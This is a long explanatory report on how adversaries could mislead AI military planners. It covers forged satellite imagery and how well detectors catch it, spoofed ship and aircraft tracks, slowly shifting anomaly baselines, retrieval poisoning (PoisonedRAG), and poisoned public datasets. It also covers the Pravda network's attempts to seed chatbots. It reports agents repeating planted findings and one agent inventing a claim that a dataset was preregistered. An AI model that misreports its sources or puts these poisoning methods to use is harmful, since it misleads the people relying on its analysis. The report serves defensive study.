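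Such pictures briefly became even easier to make that summer. On 30 July Google Earth introduced a feature that let users zoom in on a place, type what they wanted to see there and receive an altered satellite view. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the nuclear analyst Matt Korda describes using it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Within hours, other researchers generated images of bomb craters and damaged nuclear plants. Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that anyone in doubt could check for the SynthID watermark. Korda says researchers quickly disproved the watermark claim and that casual viewers would not check. On 31 July Google temporarily withdrew the feature to work on stronger safeguards.

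These pictures misled members of the public, but no public report shows that any of them entered an AI military planner or changed a military decision. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494*, an entry on the Tehran Times picture, describes the outcome as wartime disinformation. Korda doubts that such images would influence targeting on their own, and worries more about panic and public opinion. Krohley (2025) is more alarmed, and argues in *Anchoring Intelligence* that military AI platforms which draw on open sources could base recommendations on "synthetic realities", including fake satellite pictures of deployments that never took place. He gives no example of this happening. The public record fits Korda's view better, but a military that had fallen for a forgery would probably keep it secret, and the known fakes are the ones that researchers caught, so they may be cruder than those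 that went undetected.

### How well software detects synthetic satellite pictures

Forged satellite pictures are older than generative AI. Russia faked some after a Malaysian airliner was shot down in 2014, according to DW. Academic work on AI-generated ones became prominent in 2021, when the geographer Bo Zhao and four colleagues published a study of what they called "deep fake geography". The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) shows one of their pictures, a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, with its real street layout but the visual patterns of Beijing. The team made its pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (2022) explains that the model learned what one city looks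 like from above and applied that look to the map of another. The team then looked for differences between the real and fake pictures, according to Binghamton University.

Their collection of 4,032 fake pictures and as many real ones became a standard test, which helps explain some very high detection scores since. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, combined it with a much larger set of GAN fakes, for a total of about 138,000 pictures. A vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of a picture, classified 95.11% of the test pictures correctly, against 87.02% for an older design. But the test pictures came from the same two collections as the training pictures, so the result does not show how well either network would detect fakes from a new generator.

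In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States compared five detectors using 16,000 real and synthetic pictures. The synthetic pictures came from eight recent generators, mostly diffusion models, which form a picture by gradually removing noise. The team trained the detectors on five of the generators, then tested them on new pictures from those five, on pictures from the other three, and finally on those three alongside real pictures from collections the detectors had never seen.

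| Detector | Accuracy, familiar generators | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and new real sources | Share of RSPaint fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 53% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 48% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 42% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 70% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 49% |

The last column matters most for a planner, because an adversary who wants to mislead one about a particular road will probably edit a real picture rather than invent a landscape. RSPaint is an inpainting model, so it starts from a real satellite picture, and the detectors missed between 42% and 70% of its fakes. They did far better against Stable Diffusion 3.5, which invented whole scenes from text descriptions. Apart from UnivFD, no detector missed more than 12 of that model's 333 fakes.

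Training a detector on a generator's fakes can make up for some of this. One of the five training generators, NeDS, adds simulated disaster damage to real pictures, much as the Tehran Times forger did. Its fakes were among the hardest to detect in the first test, but after training on other examples, AIDE missed only two of 150 and Co-Spy only one. An attacker who keeps a new generator private would deny defenders such examples.

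The same detectors did much worse on the new collection when Arndt and colleagues trained them on the 2021 fakes. They scored 45% to 64%, where guessing would score about 50%, although they scored 98% to 100% on other pictures from the 2021 collection.

*SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. Most detectors learn the traces left by the generators in their training data and treat everything without those traces as real. A new generator leaves different traces, so its fakes pass. The SimLBR detector instead learns a narrow definition of a real picture and treats everything else as fake. Dhakal and colleagues reason that real pictures change more slowly than generators do. In training, the software mixes a little of a fake picture's numerical description into that of a real one and labels the result fake. On a difficult set of everyday pictures,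 this method improved accuracy by up to 24.85%.

That reasoning works less well for satellite images. In Arndt and colleagues' tests, SimLBR correctly recognized 92% of real images from familiar collections as real, but only 79% from new ones, because sensors and processing methods vary so much. Co-Spy's rate fell from 89% to 54%. The detectors had particular trouble with cloud, low contrast and ground without trees or buildings, and the older network in Yerzhanuly's study also mistook some images of real deserts for fakes. A detector with these weaknesses could raise many false alarms over the Gulf.

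False alarms limit how a headquarters can use a detector. Suppose a headquarters screens 10,000 pictures, of which 10 are fake. DINOv3-sup, the most accurate detector in the hardest test, caught 72% of fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of real pictures. At those rates, it would flag about 7 fakes and 700 real pictures, so only about one in a hundred flagged pictures would be fake. A military could reduce false alarms by training the detector on pictures from its own satellites, but this would help less with pictures from the web, which most need checking.

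Software can also try to mark which part of a picture someone changed, which would show an analyst where to look. Arndt and colleagues scored such software with F1, a measure that penalises both missed pixels and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A tool called TruFor reached 0.795 after training on their doctored pictures. A version trained on an older collection scored 0.951 on that collection and 0.266 on theirs. They made all their inpainted examples with a single model, so even the 0.795 may not carry over to pictures inpainted by other models.

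### How a forged picture could mislead a planner with its own satellites

A false picture on the web may mislead even a military that photographs the border itself, depending on timing and on how the military's software stores the picture.

Suppose the army's own satellite photographs an empty border road at dawn. That afternoon the brigade's commanders, perhaps posing online as a respected analyst, post a doctored picture that shows 60 trucks on the road, supposedly at noon. The planner's collection software downloads the picture, an object detector counts the trucks, and the database records 60 vehicles on the border road at noon, with satellite imagery as the source. If the entry omits the picture's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it on the way, it looks much like an entry from the army's own satellite.

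The dawn picture is consistent with the forgery, because a brigade could have left its barracks after dawn. The planner might treat the two pictures as a before-and-after pair and report a sudden movement. If it gives more weight to recent evidence, as it usually should, it will favour the forged picture.

A commercial supplier could also pass on a forged picture, or a genuine one with forged labels, in a feed that the planner treats as reliable. An intruder could replace an older picture in the archive. Software often looks for changes by comparing new pictures with old ones, so a forged older picture can create a false change or hide a real one even when the new picture is genuine. This would take much more access than posting on social media, and no public case is known.

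A new satellite pass could expose the doctored picture of the road within hours, provided it also photographs the barracks. An empty road alone would be weak evidence, since the brigade might have moved into a nearby forest. A full barracks would be much stronger evidence, and the commanders could empty it only by actually moving the troops. Chopra reports a similar public case, in which pictures of the main terminal on fire appeared online after an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger. The satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that they were fake.

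If cloud or darkness hides the border, a radar satellite could still image it. Sixty steel trucks on a road should return strong echoes if the radar's resolution is fine enough to separate them from their surroundings. But the image has to come from a source that the adversary could not alter. *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) warns that anyone can use ordinary software such as Photoshop to edit the common type of radar product, which records only the strength of each echo. A radar image from the same social media account would therefore add almost no evidence, while one from the army's own receiving station could show whether the trucks were there.

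Both checks take time, and a planner with authority to act might move the reserves before the satellite returned. Requiring the planner to get a second picture before any major move would be safer, but each forgery would then use up satellite time, and the commanders behind it might be satisfied with drawing a satellite away from somewhere else. Outside analysts may be unable to help if commercial providers are withholding imagery, as some did during the Iran war.

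Both checks would work less well if the commanders sent 60 real trucks to the border. The trucks would appear in the fresh picture and on radar, so the planner would need other evidence to tell whether a brigade had come with them.

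## False tracks and emissions in sensor streams

Radio traffic might provide that evidence. A brigade has to coordinate its battalions, fuel and air defences, so a listening post near the border should pick up far more transmissions than 60 truck drivers would produce. Ship and aircraft tracks might also show whether supplies are heading the same way. But the commanders can falsify these signals too, sometimes with much less effort than sending a column of trucks.

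### Self-reported and measured positions

Ships broadcast tracking signals through AIS (the Automatic Identification System), and aircraft do so through ADS-B. Both signals are easy to falsify because neither system authenticates its messages. Nothing in a message proves who sent it or whether the position is true. An AIS message contains an identity number, a position, a speed and a course. Ships use AIS to avoid collisions, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) requires it on all passenger ships and on other ships of more than 300 gross tons.

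An adversary can interfere with the navigation signal a ship receives, the messages it sends, or the database that collects them. Navigation signals travel more than 20,000 km from orbit and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns them out, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position, which the ship then broadcasts. Hunt (2026) notes in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that Europe's Galileo satellites have let users check that their data is authentic since 2025, but most civilian signals still lack this protection.

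Changing a ship's AIS message requires access to its transponder, which the crew already has. Adding a false track to a database may require neither a ship nor a radio. Some public AIS websites accept positions from contributors and pass them on to commercial services, so an invented track can reach a planner through a feed that a military has paid for.

Radar measures echoes and does not depend on what a ship reports about itself over AIS, so an adversary has to put a reflecting object in the right place or transmit a convincing imitation of the echo. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) calls AIS spoofing one of the most straightforward attacks to develop, whereas a false radar contact for an oil tanker would have to match the tanker's radar signature. The study assumes, but does not show, that radar is much harder to fool.

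To plant false communications intercepts, an adversary must also make real transmissions, from roughly the right place if the listeners can locate the source. A few radio operators travelling with the 60 trucks could imitate the traffic of a brigade headquarters. An adversary can fake radar emissions too. Jacob Simpson's *Operations in deception* (2020), an article on the Australian defence website The Forge, opens with an imagined air strike in which an enemy air-defence radar switches on and an AI system immediately reroutes the aircraft. A lone transmitter imitating such a radar might cause the same detour.

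A supplier may fabricate an intercept without any transmission having taken place. The Chinese firm Jing'an Technology posted what it said was a recording of two American B-2 bombers communicating during the strikes on Iran, then deleted it. US officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they doubted Chinese firms could penetrate such communications. A headquarters that bought such a recording would have only the seller's claim that it was a real intercept.

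### Invented ships and borrowed identities

The best documented military case dates from 2021. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts first noticed yachts that seemed to be hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although land antennas with a maximum range of about 60 miles had supposedly received their signals. The yachts came from simulated races, and someone had fed their positions into a public AIS site.

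False tracks of warships then began to appear in the same way. On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels seemed to be on manoeuvres, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch identified a distinctive pattern in the messages, searched its worldwide database, and found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021. Satellite images confirmed that the tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries were false. For many of the others, no satellite had imaged the reported position at the reported time.

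The false tracks mostly ran through ports and busy waters, where real warships tend to switch on AIS. Some showed apparent incursions into Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. In June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a live webcam showed both ships in Odessa. A few days later, HMS Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. An AI planner that had accepted the earlier track might have treated the real passage as the second provocation in a week. Global Fishing Watch could not establish where the tracks came from.

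In a more recent case, a supposed Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on some ship-tracking sites on 22 November 2026. By the next day, it seemed to have passed the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz, which no Iranian tanker was known to have done since July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship may not exist. It had no record of earlier voyages and no IMO number, which every such tanker should have, and several other tracking services did not show it. Analysts suggested that Tehran might be sending a message, but nobody has publicly proved who created the track.

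Sanctioned tankers falsify their own positions because switching off AIS attracts the attention of insurers and ports, while a false position makes the ship appear to be operating normally. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their positions, depending on how strict a test they applied. One tanker, the Hyperion, appeared to be on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. People in port could see where it really was, so the deception could work only on distant observers, such as a planner that relies on a tracking feed.

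Aircraft can also transmit a false identity. NDTV's *How China Is Masking Drone Flights In Potential Taiwan Rehearsal* reports a Reuters analysis of at least 23 flights by a large Chinese military drone between August 2025 and February 2026. The drone transmitted the registration numbers of other aircraft, most often a Belarusian cargo plane. On one flight it used the code of a British Typhoon fighter and then switched to the codes of three other aircraft within about 20 minutes, according to Lidovky.cz's *Čína maskuje lety dronů*.

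The disguise was weak because the drone kept its own call sign and often spent hours tracing stars or hourglasses over the same waters, which is normal for surveillance but odd for a cargo plane. The real Belarusian plane was also in the air during one of the flights. Analysts told Reuters that the flights were probably a test of deception and unlikely to fully deceive military radar. But software that looked up only the registration number could still have recorded the drone as a cargo plane.

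### Interference that displaces real ships

Most false ship positions in the Gulf are probably a side effect of defending against drones and missiles, not an attempt to deceive a planner. Armed forces interfere with satellite navigation to throw off these weapons, and the interference also affects merchant ships in the area. News reports often call all of this jamming, but jamming makes a ship's track disappear or leaves gaps in it, while spoofing makes the ship appear in a false position, even if the target was a drone.

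Raymaker and colleagues found 31 zones in which many ships had reported implausible movements together. The evidence of spoofing was strong in 22 of them, and outside reports corroborated it in 13. The Strait of Hormuz was one of the 13 more than a year before the 2026 war.

GPS interference around the Strait of Hormuz increased sharply during the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The shipping-intelligence firm Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day, according to Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz*. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that, at the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had their navigation disrupted at least once in 24 hours.

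On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, interference affected more than 1,100 ships, some of which appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Hunt also cites a Lloyd's List Intelligence count of 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, with the daily number rising from 350 to 672. The two counts measure different things, so comparing them does not show whether more or fewer ships were affected after the first day.

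In August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, put interference below its March peak. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (2026) described severe jamming in the Gulf as continuous in November. It also placed 98% of the world's recorded jamming events there, without saying who counted them. Its figure of 970 ships a day for June 2026 is probably Windward's figure for June 2025 with the wrong year.

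Iran may not be the only country interfering with navigation signals in the Persian Gulf. Analysts told The Insider (*At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*) that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be doing so too, possibly to protect themselves from satellite-guided weapons. A country that does this could corrupt the shipping data that its own AI planner uses.

Accidentally displaced ship positions can look like an important event. On 10 March, ship tracks off the Emirati coast falsely showed vessels sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, according to the tracking service MarineTraffic, quoted in *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). A planner that took them at face value might have concluded that traffic through the strait was resuming.

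Analysts can often separate this from a deliberate false track by checking whether other ships' reported positions shifted at the same time. Raymaker and colleagues' software predicts where each ship should be and marks reports as suspect if they show it more than 5 km away, on land or moving faster than 60 knots. If at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour are suspect, the software checks nearby vessels for the same problem. The affected ships in a typical zone sailed under about 30 flags, so their operators were unlikely to have conspired. An error on only one ship more often suggests a faulty transponder or a crew that is falsifying its own position.

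Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *SeaSpoofFinder* and concluded that AIS data alone cannot show who is responsible. A deliberate false track may also be harder to notice in a region where hundreds of real ships appear in the wrong place.

### How a false track comes to light

The receiver's location can expose a false track inserted into a database. The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 supposedly came only from antennas on land, although satellites also pick up AIS. One antenna in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly reported a ship near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away. But this check would have missed other false positions, whose supposed receivers were close enough to be plausible.

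Signal timing can show where a message came from. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If a ship claims to be 30 km from one receiver and 60 km from another, its message should reach the nearer one 100 microseconds earlier. If both receive it at the same moment, the claimed position is false. With enough receivers and synchronised clocks, software can calculate the transmitter's actual location, a method called multilateration. Raymaker and colleagues note that this requires dense coverage, which is not available at sea. Timing also cannot reveal a false identity. The Chinese drone seems to have reported its position correctly under a false identity, so this check would have confirmed its track.

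A radar image can show whether a ship of the right size is at the position given in AIS data. In September 2020, AIS data showed the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-metre American survey ship, on its way into the Baltic. An image from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellite showed two much smaller fishing trawlers near the reported position, but no survey ship. But Sentinel-1 covers any given place in Europe only about every other day. Global Fishing Watch could not find a matching image for a suspected false track that put the destroyer USS Roosevelt inside Russian waters, because the track was too brief.

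Some checks need no extra sensor. MarineTraffic recognised the straight lines off the Emirates as false partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings, which usually come from a compass rather than satellites. A register search alone cast doubt on the Khat Shekan. A planner could run both checks automatically, but only if its database keeps the heading and identity number as well as the position.

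A small falsification may pass all these checks. Raymaker and colleagues say their method misses displacements of less than 5 km and episodes shorter than half an hour, so their counts are a lower bound. An adversary who knows such a threshold can stay below it, and a patient one may be able to change the threshold itself.

### Changing what counts as normal

Warning software often looks for departures from normal activity. If it calculates what is normal from recent data, an adversary can gradually change what it treats as normal. Simpson suggests creating false "patterns of life" so that an enemy system comes to classify abnormal behaviour as normal. He compares this to "slow attacks" on computer networks, in which an intruder's presence grows so gradually that the security software learns to ignore it. He gives no military example, and the one that follows is invented.

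Suppose a planner watches an airfield near the border that averages 10 military transport flights a day. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily number varies, is 3. The alarm sounds when the count reaches 19, three standard deviations above the mean. The commanders want to fly in troops on 30 flights in a single day, which would currently set off the alarm.

They therefore add a few flights at a time over several months, so that the threshold rises with the traffic. Jumping straight to 20 flights a day would also set off the alarm. Eventually the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, so the alarm sounds only at 35, and the 30 flights that bring the troops don't trigger it.

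The result depends on how uneven the extra flights are and how far back the software looks:

| Data behind the alarm | Mean | Standard deviation | Alarm sounds at | Surge to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deception | 10 | 3 | 19 | Detected |
| Inflated months only, steady traffic | 20 | 3 | 29 | Detected |
| Inflated months only, uneven traffic | 20 | 5 | 35 | Missed |
| Last 12 months, 3 of them inflated and uneven | 12.5 | 5.6 | 30 | Detected |
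| Last 12 months, 4 of them inflated and uneven | 13.3 | 6.0 | 32 | Missed |

If the commanders doubled the traffic but kept it regular, they would fail by a single flight. A full-year baseline would protect the planner for only about three months, because mixing quiet and busy months also increases the standard deviation.

The effort required depends on whether the alarm counts ADS-B tracks or radar tracks. The commanders could invent extra ADS-B tracks, although radar would not detect the flights. To add radar tracks, they would probably have to fly real aircraft, and ten extra flights a day for three months is about 900 flights. Those aircraft could be empty, and every check on their tracks would still correctly find that they were real.

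A fixed baseline defeats the method, because software that always compares traffic with the months before the deception began still raises the alarm at 19. UKMTO's figures for the Strait of Hormuz show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the week to 7 August 2026, AIS showed 39 ships passing through the strait. That was about 4% of the pre-war average, but only about a quarter below the average for the latest 30 days, in which 221 ships passed through. A system that relied on the recent average would have come to treat a nearly empty strait as ordinary.

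However, fixed baselines can cause repeated false alarms. If military transport traffic at the airfield doubled for an innocent reason, such as a long disaster-relief operation, the alarm would sound on most days until staff reset it or began ignoring it. Staff could keep both baselines and investigate when the two diverge. In the example, they would have seen the recent average double while the old one stayed at 10.

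The method also fails if the surge is large enough, or if the commanders misjudge which activity the planner monitors and how much past data it uses. It could also backfire, since months of heavier traffic near the border might persuade the other side to send reinforcements there. Flights are rarely the only sign of an attack. Troops preparing to fight need ammunition, fuel and field hospitals, so a planner that also monitored these could still detect the change on the day the aircraft began arriving loaded.

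## Planted reports in news, social media and search results

Ammunition trains and field hospitals are hard to hide from people living nearby, so a planner might also detect a build-up from local news and social media posts. The commanders can plant false reports there too, at far less cost than 900 flights by empty aircraft. But these reports only work if the planner finds them and treats them as true.

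### Getting found and getting believed

A planner that uses retrieval reads only the handful of texts that search software selects for each question. A planted text therefore has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The software must select the text for the question asked, and the language model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for a language model that looks things up before it answers.)

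A planted text can closely match a search without influencing the model's answer, or be able to influence the answer but match the search poorly. Suppose staff ask whether a brigade has left its barracks. A post that only repeats the question would match it almost perfectly but give the model no information with which to answer. A persuasive article about the neighbouring government's war aims might well change the answer, but the software would probably rank it below texts that mention the brigade.

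To rank the texts, a program called a retriever turns the question and each stored text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then scores each text against the question, for example by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The highest-scoring texts go to the language model, which received the top five in Zou and colleagues' main tests.

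The team took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five short texts per question in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. As attackers, they could not read the database or query the model that would answer. Each planted text began with an opening that raised its similarity score, followed by a passage that supported the wrong answer. In the simpler version of the attack, the opening was a copy of the question.

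The results for the smallest database, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, show what each part contributed:

| What the attackers planted | Planted share of the five retrieved texts | Questions answered with the chosen falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage with the question in front | 96% | 97% |

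GPT-4 also gave the chosen answer 97% of the time under the full attack. But 96% of the retrieved texts were false, so this result is weak evidence of how a model weighs a false report against several true ones. The false passage alone may be a better guide to what the commanders could achieve. Although nobody had tuned it to the retriever, it produced the wrong answer to 69% of the questions, and it succeeded every time on one of the other two collections. An adversary may therefore need little more than a false story on the right subject.

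The attacker also does not always have to crowd out the true reports. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that a single planted text per question could manipulate the answers on several datasets.

Both attacks start from a question the attacker already knows, but a headquarters keeps its questions secret. The commanders could guess that someone would ask about the brigade, but not every question a strategic planner might ask about their country's railways, reserves or politics. They would need a planted item that works on those questions when they know only the general subject.

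### Poisoned public datasets

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested an attack of this kind. One researcher played the adversary and doctored public datasets. Another played an honest scientist and wrote the research questions independently, without mentioning any dataset. Three AI agents then had to find their own data, analyse it and write a conclusion. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro).

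The questions covered five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic, the adversary copied a genuine dataset, altered or extended it, and added a description file that argued for a false conclusion. One genuine dataset ended in 2018 and another in 2021, so the adversary invented data for the later years. The adversary made two poisoned versions of each dataset, one that contradicted the genuine finding and one that exaggerated it. The team uploaded one version at a time to a data-sharing site such as GitHub or Kaggle, in a private repository that the test agents saw as public.

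Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned dataset 84% of the time. They repeated its false findings without caveat in 49.6% of all runs and with reservations in another 9.8%. Agents that downloaded the file therefore repeated its findings without caveat about 59% of the time. Contradicting the genuine finding worked about as well as exaggerating it (60% of runs against 58%, counting reports with and without reservations), so an adversary could apparently choose which way to push the conclusion.

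Gemini accepted the false findings without caveat in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%. A one-sentence question led to a false conclusion in 61% of runs, while a long one that asked for critical analysis did so in 27%. Agents given the longer question downloaded the poisoned file less often, and when they did download it, they more often set it aside as unsuited to their planned analysis. However, they were not reliably better at recognising the manipulation.

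The agents rarely recognized the poisoning under any wording. They flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs, and in 23 of those they put it down to honest error. Some of their mistakes helped the adversary. One agent claimed that the poisoned dataset came from a preregistered study, though nothing in the file suggested this. Others repeated the description file's criticisms of the genuine dataset and trusted the forgery instead, so finding the genuine data is no protection if the forgery comes with an argument against it.

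The 84% download rate may be too high for the open web. Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to start with the team's own search tool, which covered the four sites that held the poisoned files. They confirmed that agents also look for datasets without this instruction, but not that the agents would have found these particular files among everything else online. The study used only tabular data on social questions where experts disagree. A language model scored the runs, although a person who scored a tenth of them mostly agreed with it.

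In a second set of 450 runs, the team tried two defences that needed only extra instructions to the agent. The first told it to behave like a rigorous and sceptical scientist. The second kept that persona and added a provenance audit, in which the agent had to look for published papers that used the dataset, examine its downloads and other signs of use, look for statistical oddities, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it.

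| | One-sentence question | With sceptical persona | With persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| False findings reached the write-up, with or without caveats | 77% | 55% | 9% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8% | 31% | 77% |

With the persona alone, 17% of runs still passed on the false findings without a caveat, compared with none of the 150 runs with the audit. The audit result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets in only three cases. The comparison with related datasets was by far the best predictor that the agent would rate a file as high-risk, followed by the search for statistical oddities.

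These are good results for a defence that takes so little effort, but the adversary in the experiment had not prepared for an audit. A state could fabricate its statistics more carefully, and it could choose a subject on which there are no other data for comparison. Suppose the best public data on the neighbouring country's rail freight stop in 2023, and the commanders upload an "updated" version that runs to 2026 and shows the border lines closed for repairs. A planner that used it would overestimate how long an invasion force would take to assemble. The audit's best check would expose the fake figures only if someone else had published data for the same years.

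### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt outside the laboratory to fill search results with planted material is the Pravda network, the group of pro-Russian websites that Hershkovitz discusses. It has no connection with the newspaper of the same name. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network then had about 150 sites, of which about 40 were in Russian with domain names that referred to regions of Ukraine.

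Almost all of the sites' material comes from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin influencers. Republishing it across the sites makes one claim appear to come from many outlets. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says the network's narratives include at least 207 provably false claims.

Hardly anyone visits the sites, and they are awkward to use, yet the network tries to rank highly in search results, according to Tweakers' *'Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws'*. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded from this kind of evidence that the sites are meant for machines to read, and they named the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, appeared to state such an aim when he told a conference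 of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by promoting Russian narratives. As a propagandist addressing officials, he had reasons to exaggerate what his work can do.

Claims from the network can also reach a chatbot through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources, which brought in material from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik under another name. A planner that blocked every Pravda domain could still retrieve the Wikipedia article. (The same pages may later enter a model's training data, by the route described earlier.)

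### The dispute over its effect

NewsGuard's audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. The audit's 450 chatbot answers cannot show how many of the 3.6 million articles the network published had any influence. Sadeghi and Blachez nevertheless wrote that those 3.6 million articles were now part of what Western AI systems produce.

A reply appeared that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots rarely repeated such claims, and blamed gaps in reliable coverage when they did. The two studies chose their questions very differently:

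| | NewsGuard's audit | Alyukov and colleagues' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13 questions: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
| Wording | Several types of prompt | Plain yes-or-no questions, with a request for reasons and sources |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5% |

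Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring rules. They also say that some prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. If so, the 33.6% figure is too high. Their own figure may be too low for ordinary use, because a neutral yes-or-no question encourages the chatbot to check the claim. Neither study sampled the questions people actually ask, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

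In the smaller study, only 34 of the 416 answers cited a Pravda site, and 28 of those came from Microsoft's Copilot. The three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 20 responded to the five narrow questions that the researchers had matched to particular Pravda stories.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network when asked about a data void, a subject on which good sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions. That inference seems too strong. Flooding the web should work best on subjects with few competing sources, so a successful campaign could also produce citations mainly in data voids. Their better argument is that the network does not seem to target data voids, since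 it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They accept that another campaign could target them. Lawfare describes something close to this in the work of Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation whose stories pass through so many fringe outlets that they eventually appear in search results.

Counting links to known propaganda sites would also have missed most of the errors in the study. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, and it never cited a Pravda site. Among the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim, about a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". That may matter little to a member of the public, but a planner might turn it into a 30% chance that the story is true, and a 30% chance of an attack can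 justify moving troops.

Alyukov and colleagues' findings are fairly reassuring for the public, because few people ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects, but military staff ask them constantly. The study's narrow questions included whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in Sumy and whether Odesa housed NATO facilities and instructors. An intelligence officer could easily have written either. If data voids are the problem, military planners will encounter it much of the time. The brigade's move would be a data void too, because for the first few hours the planted report might be the only text about it.

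### More recent measurements

NewsGuard ran another audit later in 2025, on false claims in the news generally, and Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше* reports the results. Ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, with rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots searching the web and answering questions about current events, many of which they used to decline. A military would face a similar choice between a planner that sometimes repeats false claims and one that refuses to answer until it has good sources, which would be of little use in the first hours of a crisis.

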